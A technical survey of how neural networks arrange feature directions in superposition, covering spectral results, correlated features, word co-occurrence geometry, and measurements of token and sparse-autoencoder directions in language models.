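τ_i = max over x of (w_i·x)² / Σ_j (w_j·x)²

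The leverage score τ_i is the largest share that feature i can have of the total squared length along any one direction x. When x = w_i, that share equals D_i, so D_i can never exceed τ_i. Leverage scores always add up to the rank of W, which is the number of dimensions the feature directions span, so the dimensionalities D_i can never add up to more than the rank. Zhang noted that τ_i and D_i roughly agree when the feature directions are spread evenly over the space.

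In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) worked out what exact agreement implies. They use the matrix F = WWᵀ, whose eigenvalues also determine the frame potential. Their main theorem is that if W has rank m and the dimensionalities add up to m, then every w_i is an eigenvector of F.

The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each feature, which again gives D_i ≤ τ_i. If the two sums are equal, then D_i = τ_i for every feature, which happens only when each w_i lies in a single eigenspace. Eigenspaces with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so the features divide into perpendicular groups, one for each eigenvalue, and each group forms a tight frame in its eigenspace. Scherlis and colleagues had already derived perpendicular blocks and tight frames from the same condition, which they called efficiency.

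With directions of length 1, the eigenvalue is 3/2 for a triangle, 2 for an antipodal pair and 5/2 for a pentagon, so the theorem separates these shapes from each other, but it does not separate one pair from another. Thirty perpendicular pairs of equal length all have the eigenvalue 2, and the theorem puts them in a single group of 60 features in 30 dimensions. A tight frame of 60 directions with no blocks also satisfies the theorem. The theorem therefore explains least about the plateau at 1/2, where a network consists of many equal pairs.

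The assumption holds only if training produces weights that satisfy it. Ivanov and colleagues tested this in 3,200 runs with 1,024 features, 16 to 512 hidden dimensions and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The dimensionalities added up to approximately m throughout, though they fell slightly further short for very sparse data, where a few features spread over several eigenvalues.

A total dimensionality close to the number of dimensions, m, is weaker evidence of structure when a network stores more features per dimension. For N random directions of length 1, the dimensionalities add up to about Nm/(N + m − 1). Sixty random directions in 30 dimensions total only about 20, so a total near 30 would be good evidence of structure. Four hundred random directions already total about 28, so the same result would be weak evidence. Networks that store this many features per dimension are also the very sparse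 ones, where blocks should matter least.

Dimensionalities that add up to almost the number of dimensions also do not guarantee the theorem's conclusion. Ivanov and colleagues include the square antiprism among the shapes their result describes, but an antiprism is a tight frame only if its two squares are as far apart as the faces of a cube. Its dimensionalities add up to 2.995 at the Thomson height and 2.93 at the Tammes height. The total for the Tammes arrangement of seven points is 2.993, but the arrangement does not split into a pole and two triangles that are perpendicular to each other.

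### Replications

Several researchers reproduced parts of the experiment before publication, using a draft of the paper and their own code. According to their comments on the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research replicated the plot for equally important features. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the clusters of dimensionality and the jumps during training "with very little fuss". Spencer Becker-Kahn obtained consistent results in very small models. The fractions are therefore unlikely to come from a bug, although reproducing them does not confirm the shapes behind them.

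Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, later added that the number of competing features has a large influence on the shapes. More competing features often gave cleaner shapes, especially at high sparsity, and so did longer training. They had looked into this only briefly.

Competition would have this effect if training selects the blocks that reduce loss most per dimension. With only 50 features in 30 dimensions, for example, the network can store them all as 20 pairs and 10 single features, but it would need 60 features to fill every dimension with a pair. It can use the best block everywhere only when there are plenty of features. The effect may be stronger at high sparsity because larger blocks need more features and because the competing single-block arrangements have so little one-active loss.

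### Jumps during training and local minima

Features reach their final dimensionality in sudden jumps. Elhage and colleagues followed one network in which every feature ended up in an antipodal pair. The dimensionalities of some features stayed constant for long periods and then suddenly jumped, and some features swapped places. The loss fell at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. They suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these.

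In his comment on the paper, Tom McGrath suggested that the network jumps between local minima, since he had found loss surfaces with two minima in the smallest model. But gradient descent with small steps cannot leave a local minimum without noise. A path that passes close to a saddle point would produce the same plateaus and drops, and training did pass close to saddle points in the planar runs of Chen and colleagues.

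A similar slowdown occurs with charges. Ballinger and colleagues placed 120 points on the sphere in four dimensions, where the best arrangement is the regular 600-cell, with an energy of 5,395. Gradient descent reached it in 186,418 of 200,000 runs, but the other runs ended at more than 5,000 different energies, the lowest of which was 5,398.65. In one successful run that they plotted, the energy fell most slowly near 5,398.66, almost exactly where some of the other runs had ended. Ballinger and colleagues think that order first develops in separate regions of the sphere and that progress slows while those regions align.

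The Thomson problem has far more local minima than either example suggests. For 147 charges on the ordinary sphere, Amore and colleagues found 8,356. Their fit for the number of minima is 0.00017·e^(0.1206N), which gives about 10^17 for 400 charges. As N grows, the average gap between neighbouring energies shrinks exponentially, and two minima with nearly the same energy can have quite different arrangements of charges. Yet the best arrangement is not especially hard to find at the sizes they studied. In a million random starts with 150 charges, the two lowest minima appeared very often.

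A network made of perpendicular blocks can also have a huge number of minima, but its losses are much more orderly. Suppose each of 15 perpendicular planes holds either two antipodal pairs or a pentagon. The shapes can be assigned in 2^15 ways, but the loss depends only on the number of pentagons, so it has 16 possible values. For very sparse data, neighbouring values differ by 0.76 times the loss from omitting a feature. For charges on one sphere, every charge affects every other, and thousands of different arrangements have closely spaced energies without these regular steps.

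## Correlated features

A solution of the Thomson problem determines a shape but not which charge goes to which corner, because equal charges are interchangeable. Independent, equally frequent features are also interchangeable, so swapping two of them leaves the loss unchanged. Features of real data, however, are usually not independent. For example, a photograph that shows fur probably also shows ears and is less likely to show windows. When some features occur together more often than others, the loss depends on which feature has which direction.

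### An energy for each pair

Suppose that two features are each active with probability p, and that when one is active, the other is active with probability r. Independent features have r = p, features that never occur together have r = 0, and features that always do have r = 1. Active values are still random numbers between 0 and 1, independent of each other. With unit lengths, zero biases and no other features active, the pair's loss is

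2t² if t ≥ 0, and r(2t² − |t|³) if t < 0

in units where leaving out one feature costs 1. This formula and the other losses in this part that have no named source come directly from the toy model and are not published results.

When t is positive, the loss doesn't depend on how often the two features occur together. When t is negative, only inputs with both features active add to the loss, so placing the features in opposite directions gives a loss of r. This loss is zero if the features never occur together, and equals the loss from leaving one out if they always do.

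Attraction appears only when the directions are shorter than 1. If both have squared length a, and t is zero or positive, the loss is

2(1 − a)² + 2t² − 3r(1 − a)t

Each output is now too weak by (1 − a) times its feature's value. When the other feature is also active, its positive interference makes up part of the shortfall, which produces the last term. For a below 1, the best inner product is 3r(1 − a)/4 rather than zero. With r = 1 and a = 0.8, for example, the best angle between the two directions is 79°. The force between the directions changes sign with the length of the vectors, and charges have no counterpart to this.

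### Two features in one dimension

In a single hidden dimension, two feature directions can't be perpendicular, so they must be opposite or the same. For the input (0.8, 0.5), the opposite weights W = [1, −1] give a squared error of 0.5. The shared direction W = [0.71, 0.71] gives the output (0.65, 0.65) and a squared error of 0.045.

If the two features always activate together, the average loss is p/3 for the opposite weights and p/12 for the shared direction. Lengthening the opposite weights to their best squared length, 1.5, reduces their loss only to 7p/24. The shared direction keeps the sum of the two values and discards their difference. No decoder could achieve a lower loss from the sum alone, because the best estimate of either value is then half the sum.

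For other values of r, using opposite directions gives a loss of r, and using a shared direction gives a loss of 1 − 3r/4, again in units of the loss from omitting one feature.

| Chance that one feature is active when the other is | Opposite directions | Shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 4/7 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The losses cross at r = 4/7, which is also the density above which an antipodal pair of independent features stops being worthwhile. For independent features r equals p, so rarity and rare co-occurrence are the same thing. In general, the better arrangement depends on co-occurrence, not rarity. If two features have only one dimension between them, and each is active in more than 4/7 of the inputs where the other is, they should share a direction even if each appears in only one input in a thousand.

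### Small networks with linked features

Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on two kinds of linked features. In a correlated set, one random draw decides whether all or none of the features are active, and the values of active features are independent. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

With two correlated pairs of features in a plane, the features that occur together ended up at right angles. The four directions form a square, as they would for independent features, but the correlations determine which features are opposite each other. Four features can form antipodal pairs in three ways, all with the same Coulomb energy. Two of these keep the correlated features perpendicular and have a loss of 2p²/3. The third makes them opposite and has a loss of 2p/3, which is twenty times as much at p = 0.05.

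Anticorrelated pairs took opposite directions. With this arrangement, every output is correct for every input, so the loss is zero at any density. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports antipodal pairs even though each feature was active about half the time, and describes this as perhaps a bit surprising. Under the 4/7 threshold, even independent features would just qualify for antipodal pairs at that density.

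Ivanov and colleagues give an example with the shape of the Thomson solution for five charges, a triangular bipyramid. They draw rock, paper and scissors as a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails as an antipodal pair on a perpendicular axis. They call the overlap "structural" because it reflects relations between the concepts. If each game has exactly one outcome at a time, this arrangement has zero reconstruction loss. Placing rock opposite paper, with scissors perpendicular to both, also gives zero loss, so minimizing the loss does not require an equilateral triangle. Placing rock opposite heads would increase the loss because those two can occur together.

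Six features in three correlated pairs cannot all be perpendicular to one another in a plane. Elhage and colleagues found that they form a hexagon with partners side by side. They said six independent features would not form a hexagon, but Jain later found that they do for some seeds. When only one pair is active, a regular hexagon with squared lengths of 2/3 and no biases reproduces the sum of the pair's values exactly but shrinks their difference to a third. Its loss is p/18 per pair, including the false signals in neighbouring outputs, compared with p/12 if the partners share a direction. With equal lengths and threefold symmetry, the best angle between partners is about 55°, so the regular hexagon is close to optimal when the pairs are rare.

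As the density rose, the partners in each pair merged into a single direction, one pair after another. The partners in all three pairs stayed separate below a density of about 0.05. One pair was merged at densities between 0.05 and 0.15, two between 0.15 and 0.2, and all three between 0.25 and 0.5. At higher densities, the solution became equivalent to principal component analysis. A merged direction stores the sum of its pair, which is the first principal component, and does not store the difference, which is the second. At p = 0.2, the first component has almost six times the variance of the second.

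Elhage and colleagues summarise these results as an order of preference for correlated features: perpendicular if possible, otherwise adjacent, and merged if there is too little room for both. The pair energy gives the same order. Where there is room for full-length directions, directions at a right angle have zero loss. When crowding shortens them, they attract each other.

In a larger model with two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions, each set also formed a nearly perpendicular basis. In the three-dimensional run that ended in an octahedron, the model first reached a solution like principal component analysis. Every antipodal pair in the final octahedron had one feature from each correlated set, which is true of only 6 of the 15 ways to pair off six features.

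Unequal frequencies also distort the shapes, even when features are uncorrelated. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features in a pentagon more frequent, the others moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the other four formed a square and the model no longer represented it.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested how much correlations make the arrangement consistent across training runs. They trained linear classifiers with seven classes and a two-dimensional hidden layer, and compared the angles between class directions for 45 pairs of random seeds. With independent inputs, the angles varied widely. Correlating the inputs in pairs made the paired directions perpendicular but left the other angles free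 to vary. When neighbouring classes around a cycle tended to be active together, nearly every run produced the same arrangement.

They also used adversarial attacks, small changes to an input that make a network misclassify it. An attack designed for one network worked on another in 5% of cases with independent inputs, 33% with paired inputs and 98% with cyclic inputs. Repulsion alone could not produce such agreement, because even if every run ended in a regular heptagon, the seven features could be arranged around it in 360 different orders.

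### Words that help to reconstruct each other

Correlations in text are more complex than linked pairs. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* trains the ReLU autoencoder on passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Its 10,000 features are the most common words, excluding function words such as prepositions. A feature is 1 if its word occurs in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and 0 otherwise. This setting, which the paper calls bag-of-words superposition, has about 1.6 million training inputs and combines realistic correlations with features known in advance. The paper compares the ReLU autoencoder with a linear one.

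The main measure is R², the share of a feature's variance that the network reproduces. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a network that always outputs the feature's mean. The paper calculates R² for ordinary passages and for inputs that contain a single word. If interference were only harmful, every word would have a higher R² when it appeared alone than when it appeared in a passage.

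The R² for "Beatles" is near zero when no other word is present and above 0.5 in ordinary passages, and the same is true of the band members' surnames. In 81% of the validation passages that contain "Beatles", the other words improve its reconstruction. Similarly, "Christmas" alone produces an output of only 0.2 instead of 1, and words such as "December" and "day" supply some of the rest. When those words occur without "Christmas", a negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal. The same output therefore involves both helpful interference and filtering.

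Interference between correlated features can help a linear autoencoder reproduce its inputs exactly. If all the inputs lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m hidden dimensions are enough. Feature i, with direction w_i, then contributes |w_i|²x_i to its own output, and interference from the other features supplies the remaining (1 − |w_i|²)x_i. For example, suppose twelve features have cyclic correlations, like the months, and the hidden layer has two dimensions. Each direction then has a squared length of 1/6, so a month contributes only a sixth of its own value to its output, and the rest has to come from the other months.

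January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the month variables form a ring in their first two principal components. A network with 1,000 hidden dimensions learns directions for the months that form the same ring. A linear decoder trained on its hidden layer recovers the months with an R² of 0.98, so reading them does not require a ReLU.

Other words form clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports, with smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology within the sciences. The paper finds similar clusters, and a circle for the days of the week, in a second collection of text. Even words that the network represents poorly, with an R² below 0.3, form clusters, apparently because the network places them along directions they share with more common, related words.

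### When the regular shapes return

Helpful interference is strongest when the hidden layer is small. The clusters of words are distinct with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800. Weight decay brings them back at 800 because it penalises the total squared length of the directions. Storing 10,000 words by filtering out interference requires a total squared length of about 10,000, whereas a projection onto 200 principal components requires 200. In the two-feature example, the total squared length is 2 with opposite weights and 1 with a shared direction.

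A smaller experiment in the same paper also produced antipodal pairs. It used twelve artificial features whose correlations follow a cycle. With up to five hidden dimensions, the ReLU network learned the same circular arrangement as the linear one. Starting at six, it placed the features in antipodal pairs instead, and with twelve, each feature had its own dimension.

The switch comes when the cross-polytope first has twelve corners. The pairs also add little to the loss if the paired features are rarely active together. With the default settings for the artificial data, each feature is active in about 36% of inputs, which is not sparse. When one is active, its neighbour in the cycle is active about 70% of the time, but the feature on the opposite side is active only about 1.5% of the time. Results were similar for data arranged on a figure of eight or a sphere, where the linear and ReLU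 networks agreed when they had two or three hidden dimensions and differed when they had more.

With real text, a single network can represent some words linearly and others only with the help of the ReLU. In a network with 800 hidden dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5, while another 4,073 words needed the ReLU to reach that level. Most of the words that the network represents reasonably well therefore depend on the ReLU's filtering. The paper does not report that these words form antipodal pairs or polygons, and there is little reason to expect regular shapes when frequencies and correlations are so uneven.

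Groups of words also lose their shared structure at different hidden-layer sizes. As the layer grows, the directions for the months become perpendicular before those for the Roman numerals, which are rarer. Longer passages strengthen the shared structure of the data and let a linear decoder reproduce more of the network's output, which is the opposite of a larger layer's effect.

### Whether pair forces still predict anything

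One could try to keep the Thomson problem by giving every pair its own force, repulsive or attractive according to how often the two features occur together. For the linear part of the network, the exact loss shows why this is not enough. With the best biases, the expected squared error in output i is

(1 − a_i)² C_ii − 2(1 − a_i) Σ_j t_ij C_ij + Σ_{j,k} t_ij t_ik C_jk

where a_i is the squared length of w_i, C_jk is the covariance of features j and k, and the sums run over all features except i. The middle term is the attraction between co-occurring features. The last sum includes terms with three different features, because the errors that j and k cause in output i can add up or cancel when both are active. For independent features these terms vanish and only pairs remain.

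"December" raises the output for "Christmas", but if a passage mentions all the months, their contributions nearly cancel, which prevents a false positive. A model with a separate force between "Christmas" and each month would not account for this cancellation.

The linear problem can also be solved directly by projecting onto the m leading principal components of C. A description in terms of forces adds nothing to that calculation. The useful prediction comes from the statistics of the data, before any training. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the circle of months in word-embedding models from the fact that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including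 those of a sphere.

Karkada and colleagues also removed every sentence in which two months occur together. The months still formed a circle at moderate embedding dimensions, which would not be expected if the circle depended on direct co-occurrence. They attribute this to an underlying variable that controls the word statistics. For months, this could be the season, which also affects the use of many other words.

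Pair energies are more useful when few features are active at once and the ReLU removes much of the interference. In this regime, they correctly predict that mutually exclusive features become opposite and that correlated ones become perpendicular when there is room. They predict which feature sits at which corner better than they predict the shape. No general theory of this regime exists yet. *The Persian Rug* (2024), which analyses the autoencoder with independent features, leaves correlations for future work and suggests starting with a sparse graph of correlated features, for which the loss may still be simple enough to calculate.

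Features can form a circle for different reasons. Twelve equal charges on a circle also form a regular polygon, but they could be in any of almost 20 million orders, and only the correlations explain why January is next to February. Some circles form without correlations. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, with every pair of numbers appearing only once in the data. The numbers still formed circles, because the network uses their sines and cosines to do the addition. Removing the directions that encode those values reduced accuracy from 100% to 3%.

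## Feature directions in trained language models

In the experiments described so far, the researchers chose the features and could read each feature's direction off the weight matrix. A language model comes with no list of features, and its hidden layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Its feature directions might overlap about as little, on average, as their number allows. They might also form particular shapes, such as the antipodal pairs and pentagons of the toy model. Evidence for the first possibility does little to support the second, because random directions also come close to the lowest possible average overlap.

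### Average overlap

The last matrix of a language model, the language model head, has one vector for each token (a word or part of a word). The model scores a token by the inner product of its vector with the final hidden state. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore treat the tokens as features and these vectors as their directions. They used the heads of four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They rescaled every vector to length 1, computed |t| for every pair of tokens, and averaged t² over each model.

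The vectors of more than 50,000 tokens cannot all be at right angles in a few thousand dimensions, and none had length zero, so the tokens are in superposition. The average t² fell roughly in proportion to 1/m as the models got wider, but the measurements were noisy, and Liu, Liu and Gore did not fit a line to them.

Random directions give the same result. If we choose the first axis to lie along one unit vector, its squared inner product t² with a second unit vector is the square of the second vector's first coordinate. The second vector's m squared coordinates add up to 1, and if the vector is random they all have the same average, so the average t² is exactly 1/m.

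In a language model, the average squared cosine t² between directions also cannot be much lower than the 1/m expected of random directions. The lowest possible average for n directions in m dimensions is (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), the square of the Welch bound. For 50,000 tokens, this is 1.5% below 1/m in 768 dimensions and 8% below it in 4,096. The gap can be much wider in toy models, where 60 directions in 30 dimensions can have about half the average t² of random ones. A rough measurement could therefore distinguish the best arrangement from a random one in a toy model but not in a language model.

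The 1/m trend excludes some arrangements, such as one in which a tenth of every vector's squared length lies along a single shared direction. The average t² in 4,096 dimensions would then be about 0.010, roughly forty times 1/m, and it would stop falling as models got wider. The token vectors therefore seem to spread over more dimensions in wider models.

How much |t| varies between pairs would be more informative. In an equiangular tight frame, |t| is the same for every pair, so the square of its average equals the average of t². For random directions in many dimensions, the square of the average is only 64% of the average square. Liu, Liu and Gore compared the variation with that of random vectors only in their toy autoencoders. Among features with vectors longer than 1, |t| usually varied much less than it would at random, especially when the features were about equally frequent. It could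 vary more when frequencies were very unequal. Token frequencies are quite unequal, falling roughly in inverse proportion to rank, so the toy result is not enough to predict how much |t| varies in a language model.

The 1/m trend may also explain why wider models make better predictions. If the final hidden state points exactly along the correct token's vector and all overlaps are small, the part of the prediction loss that depends on width is proportional to the sum of t² over the other tokens, and so to 1/m. To test this, Liu, Liu and Gore measured each model's loss on four collections of text. They fitted the losses with a power of m plus a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent was −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1. In toy autoencoders with 10,240 features, the corresponding exponents were between −0.89 and −1.01 for three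 distributions of feature frequency.

Random directions would also produce an exponent near −1, so it does not require a careful arrangement. The fit also does not isolate overlap as the cause, because wider models in these families are usually deeper too, and Liu, Liu and Gore expect the loss from limited depth to fall at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues accept the empirical connection between width and loss but think its mechanism has not yet been established.

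### The floor for a linear readout

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, argue that near-minimal overlap between features is not evidence that training has found an efficient arrangement. They look at how well the best linear readout could separate the features, not at the inner products between them.

Feature i can be read with a vector g that satisfies g·w_i = 1. The false signal from the other features is Σ_{j≠i} (g·w_j)², and its minimum over g is 1/τ_i − 1, where τ_i is the leverage score from Fred Zhang's argument about dimensionality. Leverage scores add up to m, so the total false signal is lowest when every τ_i equals m/n. The average over ordered pairs is then (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), which is also the lowest average t². Borobia and colleagues call this value the floor and divide the average false signal by it. The resulting ratio equals 1 only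 when all leverage scores are equal.

An arrangement with a lower ratio can give the autoencoder a higher loss. Three features in an equilateral triangle each have a leverage score of τ = 2/3, and their ratio is 1. An antipodal pair with a third feature at right angles has leverage scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and a ratio of 4/3. At low density, the ReLU autoencoder has a lower loss with the second arrangement.

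Borobia and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the directions are several copies of the same perpendicular axes. With 16 copies, every leverage score is 1/16 and the ratio is exactly 1, but 16 features share each direction, so no decoder can identify which of them is active.

They applied the measure to 40 published matrices. Twenty-four are dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders. The other 16 contain the directions that neurons add to the hidden state in LFM2.5-350M, a model that combines convolution and attention. The matrices have 576 to 4,096 dimensions and 4.5 to 85 directions per dimension.

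| Directions, all rescaled to length 1 | Ratio to the floor |
|---|---|
| Random directions, in the same numbers and dimensions | 1.0000–1.0005 |
| Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised model | 1.0038–1.0065 |
| The 40 published matrices | 1.0055–1.2018 |

Every published matrix was further from the floor than the same number of random directions in the same dimension. The largest excess, 20%, was in a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, and at that model's last layer it was only 2%. The dictionaries in the second row were trained in the same way as ten of the published ones, but on an untrained copy of the same model. Their low ratios suggest that the excess reflects what the trained model had learned, although this comparison uses only one model and its untrained copy. Correlated features can form clusters, which might explain the excess, since features in a cluster would share dimensions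 while others had more room.

Training may still improve the worst case without improving the average. Borobia and colleagues trained small networks with twice as many features as dimensions and calculated how many binary features could be active before a linear score with a threshold failed for some feature. With 50 dimensions, the score worked for any 4 active features using the trained directions and any 3 using random ones. With 400 dimensions, the numbers were 10 and 8. The trained directions' relative advantage on the continuous measure underlying these counts fell from 42% to 18%, possibly because the wider networks received no extra training steps.

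These networks minimised the fourth power of the error. Networks that minimised the squared error, as the toy autoencoder does, could handle at most one active feature, because some of their directions were much shorter than the rest. The published matrices did worse than random directions in the worst case too: failure was guaranteed at 4 to 40 fewer active features.

The worst-case theorems of Ivanitskiy and colleagues also suggest that good packing has limited benefit. They guarantee more active features for an equiangular tight frame than for random directions, but only by a factor of order √(log n). With 50,000 features, that is about 3.3, ignoring the constants in both results.

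### Shapes in the dictionaries

If the feature directions were known, antipodal pairs and pentagons would be easy to recognise from their inner products. In a dictionary of 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the most extreme inner products among the two billion pairs would be about ±0.1. Two opposite directions have an inner product of −1, and a pentagon contains inner products of −0.81 and 0.31.

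However, even if such shapes filled the whole layer, they could account for only about a sixth of this dictionary's directions. Perpendicular pentagons hold 2.5 features per dimension and square antiprisms about 2.7, while the dictionary has 16 directions per dimension. So these shapes can be the main structure only if most of the dictionary's directions do not correspond to features.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* contrasts the regular polytopes in Elhage and colleagues' toy model with the ordered circles and clusters of related features that researchers have found in language models. It also notes that the polytopes Park and colleagues found for categories of concepts are not the regular ones from the toy model.

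In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) examined sparse autoencoder dictionaries at three scales. At the smallest scale, they found parallelograms and trapezoids, which generalise the familiar example in which the step from "man" to "woman" resembles that from "king" to "queen". At an intermediate scale, features that tend to be active together also lie near each other, and mathematics and code features form one such region. At the largest scale, the cloud of features extends much further along some axes than others, and this unevenness is greatest in the middle layers.

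Repulsion between features does not explain any of these findings. It gives no reason for the difference between two directions to match the difference between two others, and it would push apart features that are often active together. The uneven cloud also implies a higher average t² than random directions would have. This unevenness does not necessarily raise Borobia and colleagues' ratio, because a linear readout can compensate for stretching the space.

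### Weekdays on a circle

Jake Mendel's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (Apollo Research) argues that the positions of features contain information that superposition alone does not explain. If superposition were the whole explanation, someone who knew only a hidden layer's features and when each is active could build an equivalent layer by giving the features any nearly perpendicular directions. Mendel argues that this copy would contain less information and be harder for the model to use.

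His main example is the finding by Engels and colleagues that the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order. He says that this order needs explaining, rather than the similarity of the weekday directions or the fact that they lie in a common subspace. When the features are equal, a repulsive energy is the same for all 360 possible orders.

Of all polygons in a plane, the heptagon gives the greatest saving in one-active loss, but the weekday circle is not evidence for that calculation. The toy model's heptagon has its angles measured from the origin, so directions on opposite sides have inner products of −0.90. But weekday vectors point in broadly similar directions, and the circle appears after their common part is subtracted.

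Mendel suspects that circles are only the most visible case. They are flat and easy to plot, and researchers already knew to look for them because networks that perform modular addition use them. He also points to two-dimensional maps of dictionaries, which are highly organised but should look random if feature positions were arbitrary. He cites feature splitting as well, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several related ones.

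Correlations between features may already determine much of this structure, as they do for the months in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Karkada and colleagues derive the circular arrangement of the months from a symmetry in word statistics and report that their predictions match large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* extends the approach to stars and other celestial objects, which language models place on a sphere. The sphere comes from symmetry in the statistics of text about the sky, not from repulsion between features.

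Mendel anticipates this reply in the Apollo Research post. One could add all the correlations to the description of the layer, but Mendel is not sure that a person can be said to understand a large correlation matrix. The derivation by Karkada and colleagues largely answers this concern for the months of the year, because it relies on a symmetry, which is much simpler than a matrix. It does not show that every arrangement has such a short explanation.

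Some maps and circles also form without correlations. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* explains them by distinguishing presence-coding features, which indicate whether something such as a word is present, from value-coding features, which represent a number such as a latitude. In one experiment, a small network learned to classify one US city as north-west, north-east, south-west or south-east of another. The data covered the 1,000 most populous cities and included each pair only once, so no two cities were correlated.

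A linear probe, trained to read coordinates from some of the city vectors, predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy on the original task was 98%, dropping to 93% when only the coordinate directions were kept and to 22% when they were removed. The network stores two numbers for each city, so the map needs no superposition. Mendel is therefore right that superposition does not explain every arrangement, but the task provides a simple explanation for this one.

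The weekday circle might consist of seven separate features that correlations put in order, or of two numbers that specify a position on a continuous circle. In the second case, positions between Tuesday and Wednesday might represent something too. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) looked for these positions in natural text, using 16-token excerpts that each ended in a weekday. Vectors for the same day varied widely, with a typical scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius apart.

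The preceding words could cause some of that scatter by shifting all seven days together. To remove this effect, the study replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other weekdays and subtracted the average of the seven versions. It concludes that natural text does not systematically occupy the gaps between the days. This fits seven separate features better than a continuous circle.

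### Which directions are the features?

Token vectors are easy to study because the list of tokens is known, but a model also represents features that are not tokens. Researchers have to estimate the directions of these features, and the estimates depend on the method. Shi and colleagues describe work by Korznikov and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. A good score therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. If it has not, near-random overlaps between its directions may be a property of the autoencoder rather than of the model.

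A search for antipodal pairs could also miss them. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, sparse autoencoders learned a single direction for each antipodal pair. If they do the same with a language model, the learned dictionary might contain no inner products near −1 even if the model uses many antipodal pairs.

Perfect reconstruction would not solve this problem. Suppose a hidden value is x₁ − x₂, where the two features are never active together. It could also be described as a single feature that varies from −1 to 1, and both descriptions reproduce every hidden vector exactly. The toy model has two features because its input has two, but in a language model, whether this counts as an antipodal pair or one feature depends on how "feature" is defined.

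The layers that use the hidden value could provide better evidence. The toy decoder has a separate ReLU for each feature, so one output responds only to positive values of x₁ − x₂ and the other only to negative values. One could change the hidden value in a language model and test whether positive and negative values have separate effects like these, or whether later layers respond to it as a single quantity.
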